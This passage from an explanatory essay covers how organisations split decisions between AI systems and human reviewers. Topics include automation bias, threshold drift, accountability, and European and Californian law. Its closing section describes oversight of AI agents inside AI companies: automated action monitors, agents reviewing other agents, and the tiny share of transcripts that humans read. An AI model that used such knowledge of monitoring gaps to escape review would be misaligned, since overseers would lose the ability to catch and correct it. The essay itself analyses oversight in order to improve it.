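The fact-checkers put less effort into statements when the AI was confident, spending about 40 per cent less time when it was certain that a statement was true than when it gave the statement a 50 per cent chance of being true. Yet they overruled the AI too often. The reduced effort made their own judgement only slightly less accurate overall, and most of the drop in accuracy was on statements that the AI rated less than 25 per cent likely to be true.

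Their main problem was overconfidence. Twenty-nine per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found the opposite problem. Radiologists and fact-checkers can be compared by how much weight they gave each source of evidence. If the sources are independent, each should have a weight of 1. Radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's only 0.26, while fact-checkers gave their own evidence 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. On some cases, radiologists were more accurate when the AI's prediction was withheld.

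Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. If so, experienced officers may need to see the AI's track record, and new officers their own. Feedback may work slowly, since the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

These people judged neutral facts, without having to face a claimant or please a manager. An office should therefore measure V(x) on its own claims rather than use the cut-offs of 33 and 69 per cent.

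### Training an AI to pass cases to people

If an office uses a single confidence threshold, it handles two claims the same way whenever the AI is equally sure about them, even when officers are much better at one than the other. Suppose the AI is 80 per cent sure about both a claim with a handwritten letter from a doctor and a claim that depends on a long income calculation. Officers get 90 per cent of the first kind right and 70 per cent of the second. The office should give officers the first kind and let the AI decide the second.

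Learned deferral is a way to find such patterns automatically. Developers train a model on past claims, the correct answers and officers' decisions. For each claim, the model can allow it, refuse it or pass it to an officer. During training, the model is penalised if it decides wrongly or if it passes a claim to an officer who got it wrong. It therefore learns to pass claims to officers when they are more likely than it is to be right.

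The model's predictions can be wrong if people stop behaving as they did in the training data once the division begins. Agarwal and colleagues criticise this kind of method for assuming that people's behaviour stays the same. When the researchers told people that a statement was 24 per cent likely to be true, people were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 61 per cent predicted from how people judged such statements without AI. An office should therefore measure its officers' accuracy again after it starts dividing claims.

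Learned deferral also makes the division harder to explain. An office can publish a rule that the AI decides claims on which its confidence is at least 95 per cent. But if a model has learned from thousands of examples which claims to pass to a person, nobody in the office may be able to explain why it kept a particular one. Although the office has openly authorised the model to choose, it may not know which kinds of claim it has delegated.

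### When people choose what to hand over

Some organisations let the person doing the work pass a case to the AI when she expects it to do better than she would. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) examines what happens when she can't tell some cases apart.

Suppose the AI is right on 95 per cent of tenants' housing claims but only 60 per cent of lodgers'. An officer is right on 80 per cent of both, but can't tell from the first page whether a claimant is a tenant or a lodger, so she has to treat all the claims the same way.

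| | Half are tenants | Four-fifths are tenants |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average accuracy | 77.5% | 88% |
| What the officer does | Keeps every claim | Hands over every claim |
| Claims decided correctly | 80% | 88% |
| Claims decided correctly if she could tell them apart | 87.5% | 92% |

She gives the AI too few cases in the first example and too many in the second. Her choice in the second example raises average accuracy, but lodgers would have been better off if she had decided their cases herself. Asking about the tenancy on the first page might help more than buying a better AI.

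The AI that is most accurate across all cases may not be the best one to delegate to. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent that people never use for business trips. Its designer should train it to do well on personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business trips. People may then use the new version for a different set of trips, which gives the designer a reason to retrain it again. The division of work can therefore keep changing without anyone setting a new one. In simulations, repeated retraining often produced a good AI, though not always the best one.

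### What the officer knows and wants

So far the officer and the office have agreed about what counts as a correct decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) considers what happens when they disagree. Its example is the child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. If the score is above certain thresholds, the service automatically accepts the report for follow-up. Otherwise a social worker sees the score and decides.

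Suppose the service wants to investigate whenever the risk is above 30 per cent. The social worker has too much to do, so he investigates only above 50 per cent. The algorithm puts the risk in one report at 40 per cent, and he can learn more by phoning the child's school.

If the call will change his estimate to either 20 or 60 per cent, the service should let him decide. He will drop the report at 20 and investigate at 60, as the service would if it knew what he knew. But if the call will change his estimate only to 35 or 45 per cent, he will drop the report either way. The service would investigate in both cases, so it should do so without asking him. In Xu's model, handing a decision to a person improves it only when his information is strong enough to outweigh the difference in aims, so requiring a person in every decision can make some decisions worse.

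The result assumes that the service knows what the social worker wants and how much he can learn, and that the service's aims are right. If the service has set its threshold at 30 per cent for a poor reason, a social worker who disagrees may be protecting families from needless investigations.

### How an open division can shift

With a published threshold, nobody has to pretend that an officer decided the claims assigned to the AI. But whoever sets the threshold gains a good deal of power, and that power can grow.

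Suppose that of every 1,000 claims, the AI is at least 99 per cent sure about 300, at least 95 per cent sure about 600, and at least 90 per cent sure about 800. The office starts by letting the AI decide only the claims it is at least 99 per cent sure about. During a backlog, an analyst lowers this threshold to 95 per cent, and a year later somebody lowers it to 90. Each change looks like a small technical adjustment, but together they raise the AI's share of claims from 30 to 80 per cent. By changing the threshold, the analyst has affected more claims than any officer who decides them individually.

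The AI's share can also grow while the cut-offs stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen to their division if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web. The best cut-offs would still be 33 and 69 per cent, because they depend on how people respond to the AI's probabilities. But the newer model's probabilities would seldom lie between them, so people's share of the statements would fall from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent. The remaining human work would add little accuracy, since the best division would get 86.7 per cent of the statements right and the AI alone 86.4 per cent.

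This prediction assumes that people would respond to both models' probabilities in the same way. Still, in an office with a fixed threshold, one software update could shift most of the decisions people now make to the AI. That may be worthwhile if the new model is more accurate, but someone with the authority to accept the change should know about it. An update could also make the model overconfident, so that it gives a 95 per cent probability of being right when it is right only 85 per cent of the time. The AI would then decide claims that the rule was meant to leave to people.

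Even a threshold based on careful measurement can drift. Suppose officers are right on 88 per cent of the claims about which the AI is 85 per cent sure, so the office leaves these claims to them. It then cuts staff. The remaining officers hurry and their accuracy falls to 83 per cent, so the rule now assigns the claims to the AI. With fewer claims to practise on, the officers may get worse still. The office follows its own rule at each step, but a different staffing decision would have kept the claims with people.

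If officers see the AI's advice on their own share of claims, authority over those claims can also still shift to the AI without anyone noticing, so the office has to keep measuring who is deciding them.

### Limits, expiry dates and samples

An office can make these shifts easier to notice by writing down the types of claim the AI may decide, the approved model version and the AI's maximum share of claims each month, as well as the threshold. If the limit is 65 per cent and an update pushes the AI's share from 60 to 80 per cent, the excess goes back to officers until someone approves a higher limit. The office should pick the returned claims at random, so that the AI doesn't keep all the easy ones.

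The permission could also expire after six months, or as soon as the vendor changes the model. If nobody renews it, the claims go back to officers. Someone then has to decide to continue the arrangement, which could otherwise carry on without anyone reconsidering it. But an expiry date only works if the office has enough officers to take the claims back. An office that has kept only enough staff for 200 of its 1,000 claims can't take back the other 800, so it will renew the permission regardless of the evidence.

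The office will have evidence only if it keeps sending some of the AI's claims to people. Once the AI decides every claim above the threshold, the office stops learning how well its officers would do on them, and V(x) in that range goes out of date. Officers could decide 50 of these claims each month, chosen at random, which would give 300 by the time the permission expires. If the AI is right on 95 per cent of them, a later check should find about 15 AI mistakes. If its accuracy has slipped to 90 per cent, the check should find about 30, a difference too large to explain by chance.

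Comparing people with the AI can take more claims than that. Officers would have to see the AI's probability on the claims used to re-estimate V(x), so the office would need to keep these separate from any claims it uses to test unaided judgement. The office would need about 600 claims to distinguish an officer accuracy of 93 per cent from the AI's 95, but only about 90 to distinguish 74 per cent from 65. An office with few claims may never learn whether its threshold should be 94 or 96 per cent, but it can still find out whether it is automating claims that people handle much better.

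The office can also limit which decisions the AI may make, for example by letting it allow claims but never refuse them, and sending every doubtful claim to an officer. This protects claimants from automatic refusals, but because the officer sees only claims that the AI didn't allow, she may come to treat each one as a recommendation to refuse. If the office mixes in an unmarked random sample of claims that the AI would have allowed, she can't be sure which claims those are.

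## Who answers for the decision

A claimant who believes her claim was wrongly refused needs somebody who can explain the decision and correct it, even if the office publishes exactly which claims its AI decides. Mark Bovens, a political scientist, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between a person and a forum, such as a manager, an auditor or a court. The person has to explain and justify what they did. The forum can question them and pass judgement, and the person may face consequences.

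In a benefits office, this could work as follows:

1. The officer writes down why she refused the claim and which documents she relied on.
2. The office keeps her reasons, the AI's answer and a note of which version of the AI produced it.
3. If the claimant appeals, a tribunal reads these records and questions the office.
4. If the reasons don't hold up, the tribunal reverses the refusal, and the office has to find out what went wrong and fix it.

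A silent transfer undermines the first step. An officer who copied the AI's refusal can still write reasons, but she has to work them out afterwards, perhaps from the AI's summary. The tribunal then gets reasons that could support a refusal but may have little to do with why the office refused the claim. It may also question the wrong person if the error came from a vendor's update or an analyst's choice of threshold.

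### Does accountability make people check?

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students on simulated flights in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance afterwards. Others had to justify only their accuracy, only their speed, or only how well they followed a moving target. A further group didn't have to justify anything.

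Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer of the events that the aid failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for speed or for tracking the target didn't have this effect. So if an office holds its officers accountable for how many claims they close, we shouldn't expect them to catch more of the AI's errors.

The result only partly carried over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with modern electronic cockpit displays. Making these pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996),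 an early report on this research, also describes its results in terms of whether people saw themselves as accountable.

The researchers found the link among pilots only when they looked back through the data, so it may not show that feeling accountable makes people check. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's request may have added little. A benefits officer with a secure job and no feedback on her decisions might respond more like the students, but nobody seems to have tested this. Wilkins notes in a thesis at Arizona State University that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation rather than with each other.

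Research on accountability between people gives some guidance on who decision-makers should answer to. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know, and which cares about how they reached their judgement. If people know what the audience thinks, they tend to go along with it. For example, an officer whose manager chose the AI and praises it in every meeting knows that agreeing with the AI will need the least explaining.

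There is also a practical reason to ask officers about their reasoning as well as their mistakes. As the AI's errors become rarer, each discovered mistake has to matter more to an officer for checking to be worth her while. In the earlier example, checking a claim cost £10 of an officer's time, and an officer who gave claimants' losses a tenth of their full weight valued the check at only £4. Suppose her manager discovers one in five of the errors she lets through. If the AI is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, each discovery would have to matter to her as much as losing £750. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5 per cent, the figure would be £12,000.

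As the AI makes fewer mistakes, the punishment for missing one would have to get harsher to keep a reviewer checking its work, and few offices could or should punish anyone that harshly. But a manager can ask her at any time what was in the doctor's letter on a claim she signed yesterday, whether or not the decision was wrong. That gives her a reason to read the letters in the sample the office still wants checked, even if the AI hardly ever makes mistakes.

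### Putting an AI on the organisation chart

Accountability depends partly on whose work people think they are approving. In Skitka's study, students made more errors if they believed the automated aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. Some companies now encourage a similar belief by giving AI agents names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31 per cent said their organisation presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said it listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or its work.

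The researchers then gave the managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Managers in the same field got the same documents. Some read that they had written the documents themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Krass reports 813 usable responses.

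The label made no significant difference across all the managers, but it did among those whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July 2026 version of the paper, reports that these managers were about 16 per cent worse at detecting errors when they thought the documents were written by an AI employee rather than an AI tool. They were also more likely to ask for somebody else to check the work. Managers who thought they were reviewing a person's work showed no such drop in care.

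The same managers held themselves less responsible for the documents and the AI more responsible. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises an article by members of the team, reports a shift of 9 percentage points away from the manager and 8 points towards the AI. It also reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors, but doesn't mention that this effect was limited to some of them, so a reader could easily conclude that the label had made all 1,200 less careful.

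The fall of 16 per cent is rather uncertain. If 23 per cent of the 813 respondents worked in organisations that listed AI agents, that group had about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign managers to organisations, so something else about companies that put AI on their charts may explain why the label mattered there.

A draft from March gives more detail on the method, though the July version may differ. Its measure of error detection combines the share of real errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were correct, so the 16 per cent reflects wrong flags as well as missed errors. The draft also reports that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern, which makes those explanations less likely.

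The draft also describes a payment rule that may explain some of the requests for a second check. Managers who asked for one earned money if they had found fewer than half the errors, and lost money if they had found most of them, so those who knew they had read carelessly were right to ask. Wiles told HCAMag that they were "kicking it down the road", and that may be true, but some may just have been honest about how little they had found. In a real company the second reader would have to be more careful than the first, but she too might think of the documents as ALEX-3's work.

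### A separate role is not an independent check

The manager read ALEX-3's draft before forming her own view, so this is ordinary concurrent advice, even though the chart makes ALEX-3 look like a separate member of staff with its own duties and manager. To check a budget independently, she would have to estimate the main figures from the company's accounts before opening the draft.

An AI can work independently without a title. The breast-screening AI in Stockholm was independent because neither it nor the radiologists had access to the other's readings.

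The same confusion can arise if a company assigns one AI agent to write decisions and another to audit them. The auditor has its own name and place on the organization chart. But if it uses the same underlying model and reads the first agent's summary, it will probably accept that summary even if it leaves out a hospital letter. A person who then signs the decision may feel reassured that two colleagues have already dealt with it.

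Job titles also suggest that the AI can answer for its work. Krass describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. An organisation can warn, retrain or dismiss a human Kevin, but it cannot discipline the AI, and the people who chose it, configured it and decided how closely to check it may never have to explain themselves. Wiles recommends that every agent have a named owner who is responsible for its errors. This at least gives a claimant or an auditor somebody to question, but it is fair only if the owner can control the agent.

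### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that owners and reviewers with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators believed it was shut. They made serious mistakes and received much of the blame, but the panel had misled them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew suddenly had to fly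 by hand in conditions they rarely practised for, and they stalled the aircraft.

A benefits officer could end up in the same position. Her office gives her three minutes per claim and an AI-written summary. The summary omits a letter supporting the claim, so she approves a wrong refusal. The office puts all the blame on her because she signed it, though her authority over the decision was almost entirely formal.

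One reply is that the person in the crumple zone may have had more control than this suggests. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American investigators concluded that the driver's failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and that Uber had contributed by doing too little to stop its drivers from becoming complacent about the automation. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

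The driver could have looked up, so it seems wrong to say she was blamed for something out of her control. But her employer had given her a job that people do badly, sitting for hours in front of a system that almost never required her to act. Elish's criticism is strongest on the difference between the consequences for the driver and those for the company.

Another reply is that excusing reviewers would remove accountability, one of the few things that made Skitka's students more careful. An office can hold people accountable without scapegoating them if it asks whether a competent colleague would have done better in the same position, which aviation safety specialists call the substitution test. The office could give the claim to 20 other officers with the same summary and the same three minutes. If 18 of them notice the problem, the first officer should have to explain missing it, but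 if only two do, the office should question whoever designed the summary and set the time limit.

### Why some scholars distrust human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the promise of human oversight reassures people. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person assigned to oversee the algorithm.

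Green would make the agency justify the whole arrangement before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public, or a body that represents it, would then have to approve the arrangement. For example, a benefits agency that promised to have officers check every refusal would first have to test whether officers catch wrong refusals.

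Green is perhaps too pessimistic about what people can do. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the child-protection service in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some scores. They had other information about the families, and probably enough experience to notice when a score looked odd. So the evidence Green asks for might sometimes favour oversight, and his proposal would then allow it.

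Green's review body also consists of people, which is a harder problem for him. They would read evidence that the agency selected about a system it wants to buy, and after approving many such systems they might barely read the evidence for the next one. An agency could also rely on a successful test for years after the AI or the staff had changed, so the approval would need an expiry date, like the permission to automate claims.

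Spatola makes a similar criticism of recent American policy, which he says focuses on whether an official can technically intervene and neglects whether the job allows real scrutiny. He calls the result "procedural theater". He thinks agencies should test whether staff still notice failures after long exposure to a system, and keep monitoring for over-reliance once the system is in use.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), starts from much the same evidence as Green but tries to make oversight work. He points out that democracies limit officials' terms, split their powers, make them give reasons and let courts overturn their decisions, rather than relying on them to be wise and honest. Laux wants to design institutions for overseeing AI in the same way, assuming that the overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives.

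Laux sets out six principles for overseers. They should justify their decisions, hold their posts for limited periods, decide collectively, have narrowly defined powers and work transparently. Others should be able to challenge their decisions and hold the overseers to account. Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision, as when an officer must approve an AI's recommendation before it takes effect, from oversight that corrects a decision already made. An officer who must approve everything can become a bottleneck and start rubber-stamping, while one who corrects decisions afterwards may never hear about most of the errors.

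Some of these principles can backfire. Deciding collectively helps only if each person does some work of her own. In Aghion and Tirole's model, partners who share the gains each investigate less, and a second crew member didn't reduce automation bias in Skitka's experiment. Fixed terms make it harder for an overseer to become too comfortable with a system, but they remove her just as she has learned where it fails.

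The distrust also has to apply as much when an officer agrees with the AI as when they disagree. The ministry asked Polish counsellors for reasons only when they changed a profile, which institutionalised distrust of the counsellors and, in effect, trust in the software. An office following Laux would ask for reasons whether or not the officer agreed with the AI, and would review a random sample of the decisions on which they agreed.

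### What European privacy law counts as a human decision

It often matters legally whether a person made a decision or merely signed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

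Under guidance that European data-protection regulators revised in 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person routinely applies the automated result without any actual influence over it. Otherwise, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to press a button. The oversight has to be meaningful, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. Britain replaced Article 22 in its own law in 2025, and its version also depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

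In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended the test to cases where one organisation calculates a score and another uses it. In case C-634/21, the German credit agency SCHUFA had given a lender a poor score for an applicant known as OQ, and the lender refused the loan. When OQ asked how the score had been worked out, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

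The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to applicants, and the bank might not be able to.

The ruling fits the first way power can move to an AI, where the software shapes what the person works with. It treats whoever has real authority as the decision-maker, even if a different company signs. In a later case about an Austrian mobile-phone contract (C-203/22), the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data in such a decision, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

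However, the German court's finding measures how often the banks' decisions agreed with the score. It doesn't show how many of these applicants the banks would have refused without the score, perhaps because they could see the same unpaid debts. An applicant could hardly find out, since only the bank could decide a sample of applications without the score and compare the results. Judges may reasonably treat a very high agreement rate as enough evidence, and leave the bank to produce better evidence if it has any.

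### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers a different stage. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many of those used for benefits, hiring and dismissal, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

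Article 14 therefore requires more than a signature: a person must have the opportunity to influence the decision. But a developer can comply even if every overseer always accepts the AI's answer. Laux makes a related complaint that the Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. A button marked "override" may satisfy an inspector who looks at the software, but the inspector would learn more by asking how often officers press it when the AI is wrong.

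Under the Act, a system's influence on decisions does affect whether it counts as high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system on the list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. But the developer makes this assessment before the system goes on the market, when nobody has seen how officers will use it. Matching medical conditions to a list might look like a narrow procedural task, but a tool that does only this could still determine the result once agents stop checking the matches.

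Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the uses where a wrong match does the most harm.

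A second reviewer helps most if she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 per cent of false matches. If their misses are unrelated, 16 per cent of false matches get past both. That rises to 28 per cent if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Some correlation is likely because both reviewers see the same photograph next to the face that the AI chose as the match. An agency could reduce the AI's influence by showing each reviewer several similar faces without revealing which one the AI picked.

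The rule doesn't require anything like this. The Act's introductory notes suggest that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. An agency might therefore satisfy an auditor with two signatures from qualified people. On a stricter reading, the word "separately" could mean that the second person mustn't know what the first concluded.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as benefits, employment and biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so it remains the main protection until then.

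### California's law on firing by AI

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law about employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers companies and public bodies. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying "solely" on such a system. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't do so or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

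To corroborate the output, the reviewer needs some evidence that supports it, but she may use the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a man because his scanner recorded long periods without activity. A manager who opens the scanner's log will find those gaps and can honestly say that the data support the recommendation. If she interviewed him, she might learn that the scanner had been faulty all week. The law lists interviews, personnel files and samples of work among the evidence she can use, but doesn't require any of them.

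An employer that primarily relied on the system must also tell the employee so in a separate notice when it announces the decision. The notice must confirm that a person corroborated the output and must name a contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. California thus allows employers to give a system most of the influence over a dismissal as long as they disclose this to the employee.

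Companies have an obvious reason not to say they relied primarily on software. If a company claims its manager made the decision with a little help from software, it doesn't have to corroborate the decision or notify the employee. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so the courts will probably have to.

The burden of proof makes this evasion harder. Once somebody has shown that a system was used, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager's signature would be weak evidence. A dated note of her own assessment, written before she saw the score, would be much stronger, as would records showing that she often rejects the system's recommendations when they are wrong. The law could therefore encourage employers to adopt human-first procedures,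 even though its text doesn't include them.

The sentence that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but the main duties concern a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer might therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift when it fires somebody, although the same sentence later mentions termination. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from earlier versions, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces and which covered both deactivation and termination.

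It is also unclear how much the law will deter employers from skipping reviews. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $60 of a manager's time and one skipped review in 20 leads to a penalty, skipping a review costs an average of $25, less than doing it. Punitive damages and legal fees could raise that average a great deal, but the legislature removed a provision that would have let workers bring their own lawsuits, leaving enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law is also narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions.

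To compare the rules, suppose a trained manager has the power to overrule an AI. She reads its summary for 20 seconds, agrees and signs, as she does with nearly every case.

| Rule | Would her review be enough? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, since she routinely applies the result without influencing it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer could still comply, because she was able to overrule the system |
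| AI Act, two-person check | Possibly, if a second qualified person separately did the same |
| California's SB 947 | Only if the summary contained data that she used to corroborate the output |

### What a reviewer needs

The manager in that example has authority and training but would still catch very little. To have real influence over a decision, a reviewer also needs information the AI hasn't filtered, enough time to use it, and somebody to back her up when she refuses.

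An office can check most of this from its own records. If reading a claim properly takes 10 minutes, an officer with seven and a half working hours can read 45 claims a day. If she signs 150, she has three minutes for each, which is too short for a thorough review whatever the office's policy says. Logs can show whether she opened the medical report or only the summary, but not whether she understood it, so the office also needs to test how accurately she decides without the AI. She should also be able to get evidence that isn't in the file, even if only by phoning the claimant.

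An officer's refusal to follow the AI should take effect immediately, even while others argue about the case, and she shouldn't face extra paperwork or a worse appraisal for it. To check for such penalties, an office could look at what happened to the ten officers who overruled the AI most often last year. If most of them have moved to other work, their colleagues will have noticed and may be less willing to overrule it themselves.

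That is much easier to arrange if she reports to someone outside the unit that gains from speed. Suppose the head of claims earns a bonus for clearing the backlog, and also appraises the reviewers. Each refusal they make adds to the queue and reduces her bonus. She doesn't have to order anyone to approve more claims, because she can praise the fast reviewers and give the slow ones less interesting work. A chief auditor with no target for the queue has no such reason to discourage refusals. (Outside evaluators could play a similar part for AI companies.)

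Reviewers who face no penalty for delay may hold up too many decisions, which would hurt claimants waiting for money. The auditor should therefore count the good recommendations that reviewers rejected as well as the bad ones they approved.

An office that can't provide all this for every claim could properly review a random share of them and openly let the AI decide the rest, if the law allows. If it still requires a signature on all 150, the manager who set the quota should have to sign a statement each month that three minutes a claim is enough, and answer for the claims nobody had time to read.

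## AI agents inside AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies have the same problem as an officer who must sign 150 claims a day, but on a much larger scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. People and agents share one workflow, in which a researcher asks for an experiment, an agent builds and runs it, and the researcher decides what to do with the result. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI.

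Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, divide this handover into three parts:

- **Execution:** agents write the code, prepare the data and run the experiments.
- **Review:** agents check other agents' work and watch for harmful behaviour.
- **Decision-making:** agents choose which questions to study, or authorise steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model.

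A company can hand nearly all the execution to AI agents and still keep real authority over its research, as long as it can tell whether the agents followed its plans. If it also leaves the checking to the agents, it may no longer know whether they did.

### What it means for Claude to lead the work

Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

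| Level | How people and AI share the task | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction; people make the calls and join the parts together | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a broad request; people supervise, correct and approve | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution into use | None of the work measured |

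According to news reports, Claude collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. That figure includes the 26 per cent that it leads.

Anthropic made the estimate from Slack messages and other internal records, and says it used its own models to rate the work. If a newer model rates work more generously than an older one, some of the rise could come from the change of rater. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a sample of tasks from both months without knowing the dates. It has proposed that third parties validate such measurements, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

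Even a perfect rating would describe only who does the work, and people still approve the output at AL4. In their opening summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the 26 per cent to mean that companies are increasingly handing important decisions to AI, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. The definition doesn't support that, and later in the report they describe decision-making as the least advanced of the three parts.

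They make a better point about averages, which can hide research that already runs with very little human direction. If Claude leads about a quarter of tasks overall, it could be leading about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or every task in a quarter of the lines and none in the rest. They therefore want companies to report each type of task separately and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

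OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November. That shows how much work there is to review, but a week of agent time spent tidying data may matter less than the minute someone spends choosing the next experiment.

### Fifty transcripts a week

At Anthropic, an automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system later reads transcripts of what agents did. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases then go to people. Anthropic collected these figures too, and they cover only its most-used internal platform.

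Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. They infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week from the second system's rate of flagging one or two in every thousand. OpenAI's own reporting implies that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions at the company reached human review.

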